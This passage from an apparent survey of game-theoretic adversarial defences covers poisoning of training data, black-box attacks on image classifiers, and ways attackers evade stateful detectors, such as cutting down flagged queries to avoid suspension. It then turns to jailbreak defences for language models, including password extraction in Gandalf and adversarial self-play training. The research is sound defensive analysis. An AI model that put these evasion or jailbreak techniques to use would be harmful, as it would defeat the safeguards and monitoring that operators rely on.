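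The defence also worked against five attacks from outside the framework, with accuracy between 57.0% and 67.3%. It helped when the defender was wrong about the attacker's goal, too. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to give a particular wrong label, while the defender only tried to keep the overall validation loss low. The model gave that label to 78.1% of the relevant test images without the defence and 15.7% with it.

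However, the defence did not make the model any safer from attacks made after training. Chen and colleagues trained models with a level-1 defender and either a weak attacker or none, then altered the test images using two standard attacks. The models' accuracy on the altered CIFAR-10 images was between 1.8% and 5.2%.

### How much the clean images contribute

The level-1 defence restores accuracy from 17.1% to 55.3%, but this is only 3.5 points better than ignoring the incoming data. The defender had 5,000 clean, labelled images, about a tenth as many as in the training set. Chen and colleagues report that training on those alone gives 51.8%, with the help of data augmentation (making varied copies of the training images). The 3.5-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation of the defence's results, which was 4.0 points over five runs. It is about a sixth of the 22-point gap between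 training on the clean images alone and training on all the data without an attack.

That comparison is slightly unfair to the defence, which used no augmentation. When the defender also trained directly on the clean images and augmented both sets by pasting parts of one image into another, accuracy rose to 56.7% against a level-1 attacker and 54.5% against a level-4 attacker, so the attacked images were still slightly useful.

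Other methods made worse use of the same clean images. One used them to train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the attacker's changes, but accuracy was only 19.8%. Adding augmentation and training on the clean images raised it to 37.6%, still well below the 51.8% from training on the clean images alone, so poorly cleaned training data can evidently be worse than none. R2T2 probably did better because it is designed to lower validation loss directly, not to reconstruct the original image.

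The results on MNIST were similar. The level-1 attack reduced accuracy from 98.8% to 9.5%, and the defence restored it to 94.8%, compared with 91.2% from training on the clean images alone. In a third test, on photographs of owls and jellyfish, the attack reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 55.3% (guessing would give 50%), and the defence restored it to 93.8%. This recovery is impressive because the defender had only 250 clean images, but the paper doesn't report the accuracy from training on those alone.

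Part of the recovered accuracy may come from information in the clean images rather than from repairing the attacked ones. Defenders at levels 1 to 4 raised accuracy to between 96.0% and 97.0% even when nobody attacked the owl and jellyfish photographs. Chen and colleagues explain that the corrections pass on information from the clean images, which then act as extra training data.

### An attacker who can't see the model

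In the tests so far, the attacker knew the model's parameters at every step. Chen and colleagues also tested what they call a black-box attack, in which the attacker knows neither the parameters nor the design of the network. Unlike the black-box attacks on finished classifiers, this one sends no queries and gets no feedback. The attacker has a copy of the training data, or similar data, and prepares the attack as follows:

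1. Train a model of its own and attack it at every step.
2. Continue until the attack stops getting more damaging.
3. Record the final perturbation for each image.
4. Add the recorded perturbation whenever that image passes on its way to the server.

Without a defence, perturbations prepared in advance reduced accuracy to 15.8%, about the same as the attack with full access. With the level-1 defence, accuracy was 60.9%, 9.1 points higher than using only the clean images. The defence therefore seems more useful when the attacker has to prepare its perturbations in advance. Seeing the current model gives the attacker some advantage against a defender who keeps adjusting its corrections, although the results varied a lot between runs.

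### Why a deeper attacker gains little

A level-4 attacker reduces a level-1 defender's accuracy from 55.3% to 48.6%. The defender keeps most of its accuracy, but the defence becomes worse than discarding the attacked data. The R2T2 table does not show the cycling between levels seen in the small game. Defenders usually did a little better at higher levels whichever attacker they faced, so they did not need to guess the attacker's level.

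The main reason is that the defender moves second. A level-1 defender calculates its correction from the images it receives, including any changes a level-4 attacker has made to them, so it doesn't rely on a prediction of the attack that could be wrong. In the small game, too, deeper reasoning didn't help the attacker when the defender could see the attack before responding.

The single-number model suggests another reason why higher levels add little. For very small perturbations, the best direction in that model depends only on whether the training step will overshoot, not on what the opponent does. Both sides find that direction by level 2, so their strategies form an equilibrium and higher levels change nothing. A level-1 defender facing a level-2 attacker ended 30 training steps with a test loss of 0.0124, compared with 0.0123 at equilibrium and 0.0139 without a defence. Neural networks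 are more complicated, but their small gains at higher levels fit this pattern.

The attackers in these tests may also have been weaker than necessary. While the search procedure improves the attack, it keeps the simulated defence fixed, so it ignores how the defender's correction would change with each adjustment. An attacker who accounted for this could look for perturbations that are hard to correct, and the defence could then achieve less than 48.6%.

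### What the defender has to know

R2T2 assumes the defender can access the model's current parameters, which is realistic because the defender runs on the same server. Three other assumptions are harder to meet. The defender needs enough clean images from the same source as the training data, and it began to overfit with far fewer. It needs a rough estimate of the size of the attacker's changes, because the defence worked best when its own limit was similar. It also needs correct labels on the incoming images, since its formula depends on the loss for each label.

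When the attacker had no validation set and used the current batch instead, it still reduced accuracy to 18.9% without a defence and 50.1% with one.

Some later defences need far fewer verified images. *SAGE* (2026) cleans a poisoned version of CIFAR-10 using 22 known examples (two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons). But it filters out the poisoned images, which makes sense only if the attacker has left most of the data unaltered. R2T2's attacker alters every image, so filtering would leave none to train on.

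Defending against an attacker who changes the training labels requires a different method. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, simulate such an attacker during training. In each round, the simulated attacker flips the labels of a random selection of the training examples that most influence the classifier. The classifier then takes a training step on the altered data. As the attacker changed more labels, their method stayed more accurate than other robust methods.

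The order of moves is also reversed. In R2T2 the attacker commits first and the defender reacts, whereas Bal and colleagues let the attacker see the model before choosing which labels to flip. Simulating the attacker matters more in their setting because the defender can't wait for the attack and then correct it.

### Attackers who plan ahead

R2T2's players consider only the current training step, and Chen and colleagues leave longer planning to future work. An attacker who plans further ahead can do much more damage. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, compared the two kinds of attacker on a CIFAR-10 model that kept learning from new images. An attacker who planned one step ahead reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 72.1% in one update. The other attacker used 1,000 updates to make the model sensitive to one particular batch, while keeping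 its accuracy normal. Training on that batch then reduced accuracy from 82.1% to 27.7% in a single update, even though the batch was clean.

An R2T2 defender would judge each preparatory batch by its immediate effect on the validation loss, but this attack is designed to keep that effect small. The defender's constant corrections might still disrupt the preparation. Chen and colleagues cite the attack but didn't test their defence against it.

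Planning over a whole training run has since become more practical. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) calculate how a change to the training data would affect the finished model by tracing the effect back through every training step. They reduced accuracy from 92% to 78% by altering only 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, whereas the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same conditions. Their attacker didn't have to keep its changes invisible, so a human check might have caught some of them. Even so, optimising a defence one step at a time doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker that plans over the whole run.

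### Perturbations fixed in advance

Much of the recent work on altered training images comes from people who want to protect their pictures. They add faint perturbations so that a company can't train a useful model on copies of the images. The owner then has the role of R2T2's attacker, and the company that of its defender. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) uses the same order of moves as R2T2, with the owner committing first and the model responding.

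Data owners have to choose their perturbations before they publish, which gives anyone who wants to train on the data time to find a way round them. Some perturbations still work fairly well. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy for a model trained adversarially to resist its perturbations, 21.5% lower than with the original images.

Other attacks on training data are easy to defeat. *Learning to Confuse* (2019) introduced Deep Confuse, which trains a neural network to generate the perturbations. Chen and colleagues describe it as a variant of their level-1 attack, averaged over the whole training run. In their tests, Deep Confuse reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 74.8% to 24.7%, and the level-1 defence restored it to 62.5%. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong,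 2026) got much closer to full recovery with UEraser, an existing method that applies a fixed set of three image transformations with random variations. UEraser reached 89.7% against Deep Confuse, compared with 91.9% on clean data, and needed no clean images.

UEraser may not beat R2T2's own attacker, which recalculates its perturbations as the model changes. Random cropping, a simpler defence of the same kind, left accuracy at 22.1% when Chen and colleagues tried it against their level-1 attack. Dang and colleagues leave testing against an adaptive opponent to future work.

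They also tried tailoring the transformations to one type of perturbation. Against that type, the tailored version reached 80.0%, compared with 77.3% for a random choice from the same transformations. Against Deep Confuse, which it wasn't designed for, it reached 70.3%, compared with 90.4% for the random choice. Predicting the wrong attack therefore lost far more than predicting the right one gained. UEraser, which wasn't tailored to any of the attacks, did better than the tailored version against all six types of perturbation, including the one the tailored version was designed for.

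## Classifier defences facing attackers that know of them

Most of the attackers in the image tests so far knew nothing about the defence they faced. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues introduced the idea of a self-adaptive attacker in their work on black-box attacks. They used reinforcement learning to train attacks and defences, first separately and then against each other.

### How each side learns

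The experiments used two of the label-only attacks that start from a different image and move it towards the original. BAGS takes partly random steps, while HSJA sends batches of queries to estimate the best direction. The trained versions adjust settings such as step size, which the designers had chosen by hand, and training rewards them for moving the image closer to the original.

The defence looks for queries that resemble each other. A neural network turns each image into a short code, which should change little if an attacker rotates or crops the image. The defence stores the code of the last query it flagged as part of an attack. If a new query's code falls within a certain radius of the stored one, the defence returns the classifier's second-ranked label instead of rejecting the query, because a rejection would show the attacker that the query had been detected.

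The simple version of the defence uses a fixed radius. The trained version chooses a radius for each query, and is rewarded for catching attacks and penalised for giving honest users wrong answers. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call this an active defence because it changes the system's answers during an attack. They argue from HSJA's convergence guarantee that a classifier that always returns its true prediction will eventually lead the attacker to a good adversarial example, so the defence must sometimes return a false one. It must also be able to answer the same image differently depending on earlier queries, or honest users would get the same false answers.

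Each side treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment and doesn't predict its next move, which the paper describes as "0th level recursive reasoning". But training against a fixed opponent produces an approximate best response to it, which is what a level-k player computes. If the standard attack is level 0, a defence trained against it is level 1, an attack trained against that defence is level 2, and so on. The defender needs a working copy of the attack to train against, but it doesn't have to predict individual queries.

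### The results of each pairing

Each figure in the table is the percentage of 100 attacks that succeeded within 5,000 queries against a normally trained classifier.

| Attack | Defence | CIFAR-10, BAGS | CIFAR-10, HSJA | MNIST, BAGS | MNIST, HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 5% | 100% | 3% | 73% |
| Trained | None | 100% | 100% | 78% | 74% |
| Standard | Fixed radius | 0% | 7% | 22% | 2% |
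| Trained | Fixed radius | 93% | 85% | 29% | 61% |
| Standard | Trained against this attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained against that defence | Frozen | 30% | 2% | 39% | 36% |
| Frozen | Retrained against that attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both learning, best run for the attacker | | 5% | 23% | 8% | 36% |
| Both learning, best run for the defender | | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed-radius defence looks excellent against standard HSJA on CIFAR-10, where it cuts successes from 100% to 7%. Training the attack brings them back to 85%. BAGS shows how misleading an attack's default settings can be: it goes from 5% to 100% on CIFAR-10 with no defence in place. (On MNIST, the fixed-radius defence actually raised standard BAGS's success rate from 3% to 22%, which the paper doesn't explain.)

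The trained defence stops the standard attacks completely. An attack trained against it regains some success, but retraining the defence removes that gain. As in the small game, the side that adapted last has the advantage. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that active defences are necessary, but that they must also adapt because adaptive attackers can evade them.

The swings get smaller on CIFAR-10, where trained attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time against the fixed radius but 2% to 30% against the trained defence. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues see signs of an equilibrium in the later rounds, which seems optimistic because the last two rows come from the same set-up with different training settings, and HSJA's success on MNIST ranges from 0% to 36%. They acknowledge that training both sides at once is not guaranteed to converge.

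The paper also gives 36% as the attacker's best result against its adaptive defence. That figure leaves out the 39% that BAGS achieved on MNIST against the frozen defence, which is the kind a company has if it trains a defence once and then leaves it running.

A defence that beats the latest attack may have lost its protection against others. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) reported this from an earlier experiment with alternating training, in which each attack or defence worked well against its immediate predecessor but not necessarily against older ones. Something similar happened when Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested their retrained defence against OARS, a published method for adapting attacks to defences that look for similar queries. On CIFAR-10, HSJA with OARS succeeded 50% of the time against both their defence and Blacklight, an existing defence of the same type. Retraining their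 defence against OARS reduced the attack's success rate to 5%, but a defender has to encounter or guess the new attack before retraining against it.

### How close is close enough?

An attack in these tests counts as successful if the final image is within a distance of 3 from the original. This distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The limit is generous compared with the 0.5 that Croce and colleagues allowed in one of their own CIFAR-10 tests.

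A stricter limit would make the active defences look better. Trained HSJA ended at an average distance of 0.39 with no defence but 2.12 against the fixed radius, so many of its successes there must have involved fairly large changes. A stricter limit would probably also make adversarial training look better, which the paper says adds only limited robustness. Standard HSJA succeeded every time against both the normal and the adversarially trained classifier, but its average distance was 0.41 without adversarial training and 0.75 with it.

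The defences reduced accuracy only slightly for honest users. The classifier labelled 91.7% of harmless CIFAR-10 images correctly without a defence and at least 91.4% with a trained one. However, half of all queries in those tests came from an attacker. With no attacks, accuracy fell to between 90.5% and 91.0%, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest retraining the defence if attacks become rarer or more common. A customer who sends twenty photographs of the same product would be harder to handle, since those queries look much more like an attack than a series of unrelated images does.

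### Shaping the scores an attacker sees

Some defences respond to a predicted attacker but are not described in terms of levels. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022; not the Chen who led the work on R2T2) start by observing that most attacks on a classifier's scores are greedy, meaning that the attacker tries a small change and keeps it if the margin falls. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label, and the attack succeeds when the margin drops below zero.

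The defence, AAA, is in effect a best response to attackers who keep a change only if it lowers the margin they see. Its simplest version divides the margin into intervals of 6 units and reverses the order within each. When an attacker lowers the true margin from 5 to 4, the reported margin rises from 1 to 2, so the attacker discards a change that was working. The predicted label stays the same because the reversal never changes the margin's sign.

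On CIFAR-10, 2,500 queries of the Square attack reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. An adversarially trained classifier kept 67.4% accuracy, and one with AAA kept 80.6%. AAA increased the time per image from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds.

An attacker who expects the reversal can read the scores the other way round. Chen and colleagues tested this with 100 queries, and accuracy fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. They therefore designed a second version that distorts the margin in a smooth wave, so that it is only sometimes reversed. This version kept accuracy at 76.4% or higher against both of the informed attackers they tried.

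That result did not hold against a more inventive attacker. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) ran the ordinary Square attack and three versions adjusted to deal with misleading scores, each with 2,500 queries per image. The table gives one ImageNet classifier's accuracy on images it labelled correctly before the attack.

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Most damaging of the four attacks |
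|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Random noise added to the image | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| AAA, reversed | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| AAA, wave | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 66.3% |

The reversed version of AAA is the best defence in the table against the attacker it is designed to counter, but by far the worst of the four against an attacker that anticipates it. Random noise, which doesn't rely on assumptions about the attacker's behaviour, overtakes both versions of AAA once the attacker can choose its tactics.

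Dashed Line Defense is designed for attackers who read the scores either way. As the true margin falls, the reported margin keeps jumping between two branches, rising along one and falling along the other, so neither reading is reliable for long. The worst-case result isn't quite a Nash equilibrium, though Fu and colleagues call it one. Against the attack that did most damage to Dashed Line Defense, reversed AAA kept 68.5% accuracy and Dashed Line kept 66.3%, so a defender who was sure of facing that attack would switch to reversed AAA. The attacker would then switch too, and push accuracy down to 17.5%. With 1,000 test images, the gap between 66.3% and 68.5% may be due to chance, but the figures as they stand form the same kind of cycle as the small game. A defender who secretly used reversed AAA for 18% of images and Dashed Line for the rest would keep 66.7%, a gain of less than half a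 point.

Randomness within the defence made little difference. A version of Dashed Line that picks its branch by chance scored 66.6% in the worst case, and Fu and colleagues consider it easier to bypass. Attackers usually counter a random defence by sending the same query several times and averaging the answers. Javeri and colleagues point out that averaging removes noise but not a consistent bias. They tested their Gradient Confusion defence against two informed attacks, one of which used averaging, and took the more damaging result as their main figure. They report that the defence held up.

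### Pushing back against the attack

The anti-adversary layer changes the image instead of the scores, shifting the image towards the label the classifier already predicts. In *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, Alfarra and colleagues report that the layer greatly improves accuracy under attacks that use scores. After 10,000 queries from one such attack, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was 4.8% accurate without the layer and 72.7% accurate with it. For a classifier already trained to resist attacks, the layer raised accuracy under the Square attack from 66.2% to 80.7%.

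They also prove a theorem about the number of queries a simple score-based attack needs. If the layer's step is at least as long as the attacker's, the attack fails however many queries it makes. If the layer's step is half as long, the query budget in the theorem grows by a factor of between 1.3 and 2. But the proof assumes that the layer moves along the same randomly chosen direction as the attacker, which a defender would have to know. The actual layer follows the classifier's own gradient instead.

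Alfarra and colleagues concede that the layer offers no extra protection against a fully informed attacker, because it reinforces any label the attacker has already changed. They consider this the least realistic scenario, and suggest that users could choose between two classifiers that are equally robust in the worst case by comparing their resistance to black-box attacks.

The retest by Croce and colleagues undermines this argument, because the label-only attack that removed the layer's benefit was a black-box attack and needed no knowledge of the defence. Attacks prepared on the underlying classifier reduced accuracy slightly further, to 63.7% with or without the layer.

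For all nine defences in that study, the table shows accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, as originally reported and as retested with attacks chosen for each defence.

| Defence | Reported | Retested | Same classifier without the defence | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Hedge defence (raises the loss for all labels at once) | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
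| Reversal using images' natural structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Layer designed to settle at stable points | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Purifier guided by an attack detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Purifier based on a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Purifier with a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Correction of the network's internal signals | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
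| Purifier guided by label consistency | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

(The eighth row uses smaller perturbations than the others. The retesters' own copy of that defence scored 34.5% under the original type of attack.)

Four of the defences made an already robust classifier slightly worse. The purifier based on a generative model protected a classifier that otherwise had no protection, but at 33.7% it was far below what adversarial training achieves, and it took 176 times as long.

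Part of the overestimate came from a technical error. Two of the original evaluations used a standard toolkit to prepare attacks on the underlying classifier, then tested them on the defended one. When the toolkit fails to fool the underlying classifier, it returns the image unaltered. Both classifiers were already fairly robust, so most of the "attacks" were unaltered photographs. For the layer that settles at stable points, this raised the estimate from 52.2% to 60.9%.

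Researchers are still developing defences of this kind. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* names the hedge defence as the closest to its own method among defences for older models. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) builds on that method. The hedge defence's failure is a good reason to retest both newer defences against attackers who know how they work, though it doesn't prove that they will fail.

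### What extra queries are worth

Defenders can reply that an attacker rarely starts with a description of the defence. Chen and colleagues argue that attackers would have to use queries to discover that the scores are misleading, and then work out how the defence works. The reinforcement-learning experiments support the first claim. Training an attack took between 5,000 and 100,000 queries, in addition to the 5,000 allowed for each later attack. Needing that many queries could be a serious obstacle if each one costs money or if somebody is watching the logs.

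Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) note in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that a query the system recognises as harmful can lead to throttling or a suspended account. Earlier attacks made many such queries, which probably made them useless against a real security filter. They designed attacks that triggered between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer. If a service suspends an account after 50 flagged queries, an attack that normally triggers 1,000 needs 20 accounts, and a 7.3-fold reduction cuts this to three. Some of the new attacks needed far more queries in total, so they would suit an attacker who worries more about detection than about the total number of queries.

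Recent results on detection are mixed. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that OARS could evade the paper's detector only by adding so much noise that the attack no longer served its purpose. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight detected almost every run of the rival attacks, but that a randomised version of the paper's own attack evaded it. A high detection rate against existing attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch new ones.

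Language models are also starting to replace the human effort that Chen and colleagues mention. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences without help. One agent broke 13% of the real defences and a stronger model broke 21%. Those figures date from March 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do.

The argument based on how many queries an attack needs applies only to attackers who have to learn from the live system. An attacker with a copy of the classifier, or a similar one, can prepare the attack offline and send a single image.

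### What a fair test would include

Croce and colleagues recommend several steps for testing defences that optimise their reply to each input. Most of them carry over to a level-k defence, which needs some further checks because it depends on a model of the attacker. A fair test would include:

1. The same classifier with no defence, and with a defence that picks its replies at random, to isolate what the prediction contributes.
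2. Attacks prepared on the undefended classifier, including near misses, because the defence's own changes may turn a near miss into an error.
3. At least one attack that uses scores and one that uses only labels.
4. An attacker who can run the defender's entire calculation, including its model of the attacker, its level and its data. Only the defender's future random draws stay secret.
5. Attackers at levels the defender didn't expect, and attackers whose level-0 strategy differs from the one it simulates.
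6. A final stage in which the defence stays fixed while the attacker continues to learn.

The main result should be the defence's accuracy against the most damaging of these attackers, as in the right-hand column for Dashed Line. The average would hide a result like AAA's 17.5%. According to Croce and colleagues, an informed attack that does less damage than an uninformed one is usually badly designed.

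R2-B2's tests cover part of this list. The level-2 attacker simulates the level-1 defender, which is a strong form of the fourth check. However, this attacker assumes that the defender reasons at level 1, and it plans only one round ahead. An attacker free to choose any sequence of perturbations might do better.

The test should also put the defender in realistic conditions. The defender shouldn't learn the correct label after each query unless it would in service, and it should face mostly harmless traffic, including customers who send many similar images. The test report should state how much computing time the defence adds to each answer, how many queries the attacker needed, how many of those the system flagged, and how many the attacker used for training beforehand.

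## Simulated attackers in defences for language models

Defenders can't list every text an attacker might send to a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^94 possible passages of 20 tokens. A surrogate model like the one in R2-B2 would also work poorly, because changing one word can change the reply completely. Defenders therefore use a search program or another language model to produce a sample of plausible attacks. They can do this during a conversation, to decide whether to answer a prompt, or beforehand, to train the model.

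### A conversation as a game tree

In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu (2025) simulate the attacker during the conversation. They study jailbreaks, where a user tries to make the model break its rules. In their game tree, each branch is a possible prompt or reply, and the model can accept, reject or redirect each prompt. A conversation ends in a jailbreak, a safe exchange or a block. A jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender a payoff of −1. The other two outcomes give both a payoff of 0.

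In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before choosing. Here the defender leads, because the attacker reads each reply before writing the next prompt. To choose a reply, the defender works backwards from the end of the game tree and finds the attacker's best next prompt after each possible reply.

Suppose a prompt asks the model to play a fictional character who gives dangerous advice. Accepting leads to a jailbreak, and rejecting ends the exchange safely. Redirecting, by offering a safer tip, avoids immediate harm but lets the attacker build on the reply, for example with a follow-up question about the character. In theory the defender can still reject the follow-up, so redirecting is risky only because a real model may not recognise the follow-up as harmful.

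The payoffs do not penalise unhelpfulness. A safe exchange and a block earn the defender the same payoff, so a defender who blocked every prompt would get the highest possible score.

### How the Purple Agent looks ahead

The full tree is too large to search, so Han and Zhu's defender, the Purple Agent, explores only the part near the current conversation. It uses a method from robotics called a rapidly-exploring random tree, which finds a route through a space too large to map. The search generates a random prompt, finds the most similar prompt already in the tree, and writes a new one between the two. The branch ends if the model refuses the new prompt, but the search can continue from there if the model answers safely.

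For each incoming prompt, the agent does the following:

1. Compare the prompt with a stored list of dangerous ones, and block it if it is too similar to any of them.
2. Otherwise, let the model answer, and check whether the answer is a jailbreak.
3. If it is, add the prompt to the list.
4. If it isn't, simulate several prompts that an attacker might send next, try them on the model, and add any that succeed to the list.

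The agent measures similarity by the distance between numerical representations of the two prompts. It blocks any prompt within 0.35 of a stored one, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.94, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

The agent is simpler than the theory because it decides only whether to block, not whether to reject or redirect. Its simulated attacker also tries prompts on the model without the blocking rule, so it behaves like an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. That makes the agent a level-1 defender, whereas the leader in a Stackelberg game would expect the attacker to respond to the defence actually in place.

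Step 2 has a problem similar to R2-B2's need for the correct class. If the agent can reliably tell that an answer is a jailbreak, it could withhold that answer, but it uses the information only to block later prompts.

### What the tests measured

Han and Zhu ran the attack search on the language model DeepSeek-V3, with and without the agent. A "guided" version of the search simulated several continuations and followed those that produced the most jailbreaks. The table gives the average number of jailbreaks over five runs.

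| Prompts sent | Plain search, no defence | Plain search, Purple Agent | Guided search, no defence | Guided search, Purple Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.6 | 4.2 | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 34.8 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| 200 | 54.4 | 13.3 | 79.0 | 39.4 |

The agent prevented just over three quarters of the jailbreaks from the plain search at every length. It prevented 71% of those from the guided search at 50 prompts, but only 50% at 200. Results also varied between models: with 100 guided prompts, jailbreaks fell by 62% on DeepSeek-V3, 42% on Qwen-Plus, 35% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% on Llama 3.1 70B. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak would typically have succeeded in all of these settings.

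It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from simulation, because Han and Zhu didn't test the agent with its simulations turned off. At 200 guided prompts, half of the blocks were due to simulated attacks and half to attacks that had already worked. The number of blocks also seems too small to explain some of the results. In the 50-prompt guided runs, the agent blocked about two prompts on average, yet there were 12 fewer jailbreaks. One block can prevent several jailbreaks, because the search can't build on a blocked prompt, but Han and Zhu don't explain such a large effect.

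The test attackers used the same kind of search that the agent simulates, which is the best case for a level-1 defender. Han and Zhu don't describe any of these attackers as knowing the blocking rule. An attacker who knew the rule would have a reason to look for prompts unlike its earlier successes.

Han and Zhu also argue that the agent brings the game close to a local equilibrium, in which the attacker gains little by trying similar prompts. Their definition limits the *average* success of nearby prompts, but an attacker needs only one that works. If one nearby prompt in 100 works, the average is only 1%, and a patient attacker will still find it. Their evidence is a plot in which successful jailbreaks form dense clusters without the agent and isolated points with it. But a rule that blocks every prompt close to a known jailbreak would also produce isolated points, even if the attacker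 could succeed just as easily elsewhere.

Every prompt in the tests came from an attacker, so the tests didn't measure how often the agent would block an honest user. The small number of blocked prompts is therefore not enough to support the claim that the defence is precise.

### Attack and defence programs written in turn

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) have a language model write short computer programs that play both sides of a game. One of their test games is Gandalf, in which a chatbot holds a secret password and the attacker tries to extract it. An attack program consists of a prompt and a function that reads the password out of the reply. A defence program consists of instructions for the chatbot, a check on incoming prompts and a check on outgoing replies. The game comes with seven defences of increasing strictness, the last of which combines the checks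 from levels 3 to 6.

The researchers first generated only attackers. For each new program, they gave the language model earlier attack programs, their results, and the first level those programs had failed to beat. The most successful version kept an archive of varied programs and replaced one only if a similar program did better. Its attackers had median success rates of 70% to 100% on the first six levels and 0% on the seventh. A baseline in which the language model received no results never beat levels 5 to 7.

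Next, the researchers selected 18 of the successful attackers, three for each beaten level, and had the language model write new defences. A defence counted only if it still answered harmless questions. Within ten rounds, the new defences had stopped all 18 attackers. Dharna and colleagues suggest that automated self-play would probably fix weaknesses as soon as attackers found them.

The experiment gives only weak support for that prediction. Each new defence faced the same 18 attackers, which could not respond, and the main results include no test against unseen attackers. The baseline that was given no results also stopped all 18, so the defences may not have needed information about their opponents. The task was also easy because no attacker had beaten level 7, so combining the existing checks would probably have been enough.

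### Training the attacker and the defender together

If both sides keep learning, the defender can't rely on beating a fixed set of attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to make it harder to recognise, or a harmless request to make it look suspicious, and the defender answers it. A second model judges the result, and the defender loses points both for harmful answers and for refusing harmless requests. The model reasons privately before it writes in either role.

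Liu and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach an equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof relies on a refusal always scoring 0:

1. Suppose some prompt produced a harmful answer, with a score below 0 for the defender.
2. The attacker could always send that prompt, so at equilibrium the defender's average score would also be below 0.
3. The defender could then do better by refusing everything and scoring 0, which contradicts the assumption that it was already playing a best response.

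Training is not guaranteed to reach this equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the judge. The proof also assumes an attacker that can send any prompt, while the attacker used in training can send only what it has learned to write.

In practice, training reduced harmful answers but did not eliminate them. WildJailbreak is a collection of disguised harmful requests, and the original Qwen2.5-14B model gave harmful answers to 74.2% of them. Training on a fixed set of attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and Self-RedTeam reduced it to 37.2%. On DAN, a collection of role-play jailbreaks, the two kinds of training did about equally well, with harmful answer rates of 10.4% and 10.6%.

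Some of the gain carried over to automated attackers that Liu and colleagues hadn't used in training. These attackers adapt to the model's replies but have no information about how it was trained. The table gives their success rates against the same 14B model.

| Attack | Original model | After Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewrites one prompt repeatedly) | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (optimises one prompt) | 17.0% | 10.5% |
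| X-Teaming (plans a whole conversation) | 76% | 66% |

The smallest relative improvement was against X-Teaming, which spreads its attack over several turns, whereas the attacker used in training sends a single prompt. This comparison doesn't include the model trained on fixed attacks, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from training the attacker and defender together.

### Why the strength of the simulated attacker matters

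AdvGRPO, a later system from Microsoft, trains the attacker and the defender as separate models (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Attack and Defend*). It first trains the attacker alone, then alternates between updating the attacker and the defender, ten steps at a time. The paper compares AdvGRPO with Self-RedTeam and with AdvGame, which also trains two models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from four standard collections that succeeded, and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. All the defenders started from Qwen2.5-7B.

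| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

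(AdvGame's developers supplied the figures for the two rival systems. Liu and colleagues report that their own 7B model answered 96.0% of the harmless requests.)

Doubling the attacker's size made the defender safer on all four collections. Skipping the attacker's initial training raised the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, though results varied widely between runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones, so a defender facing an untrained attacker soon wins almost every time and has little to learn from.

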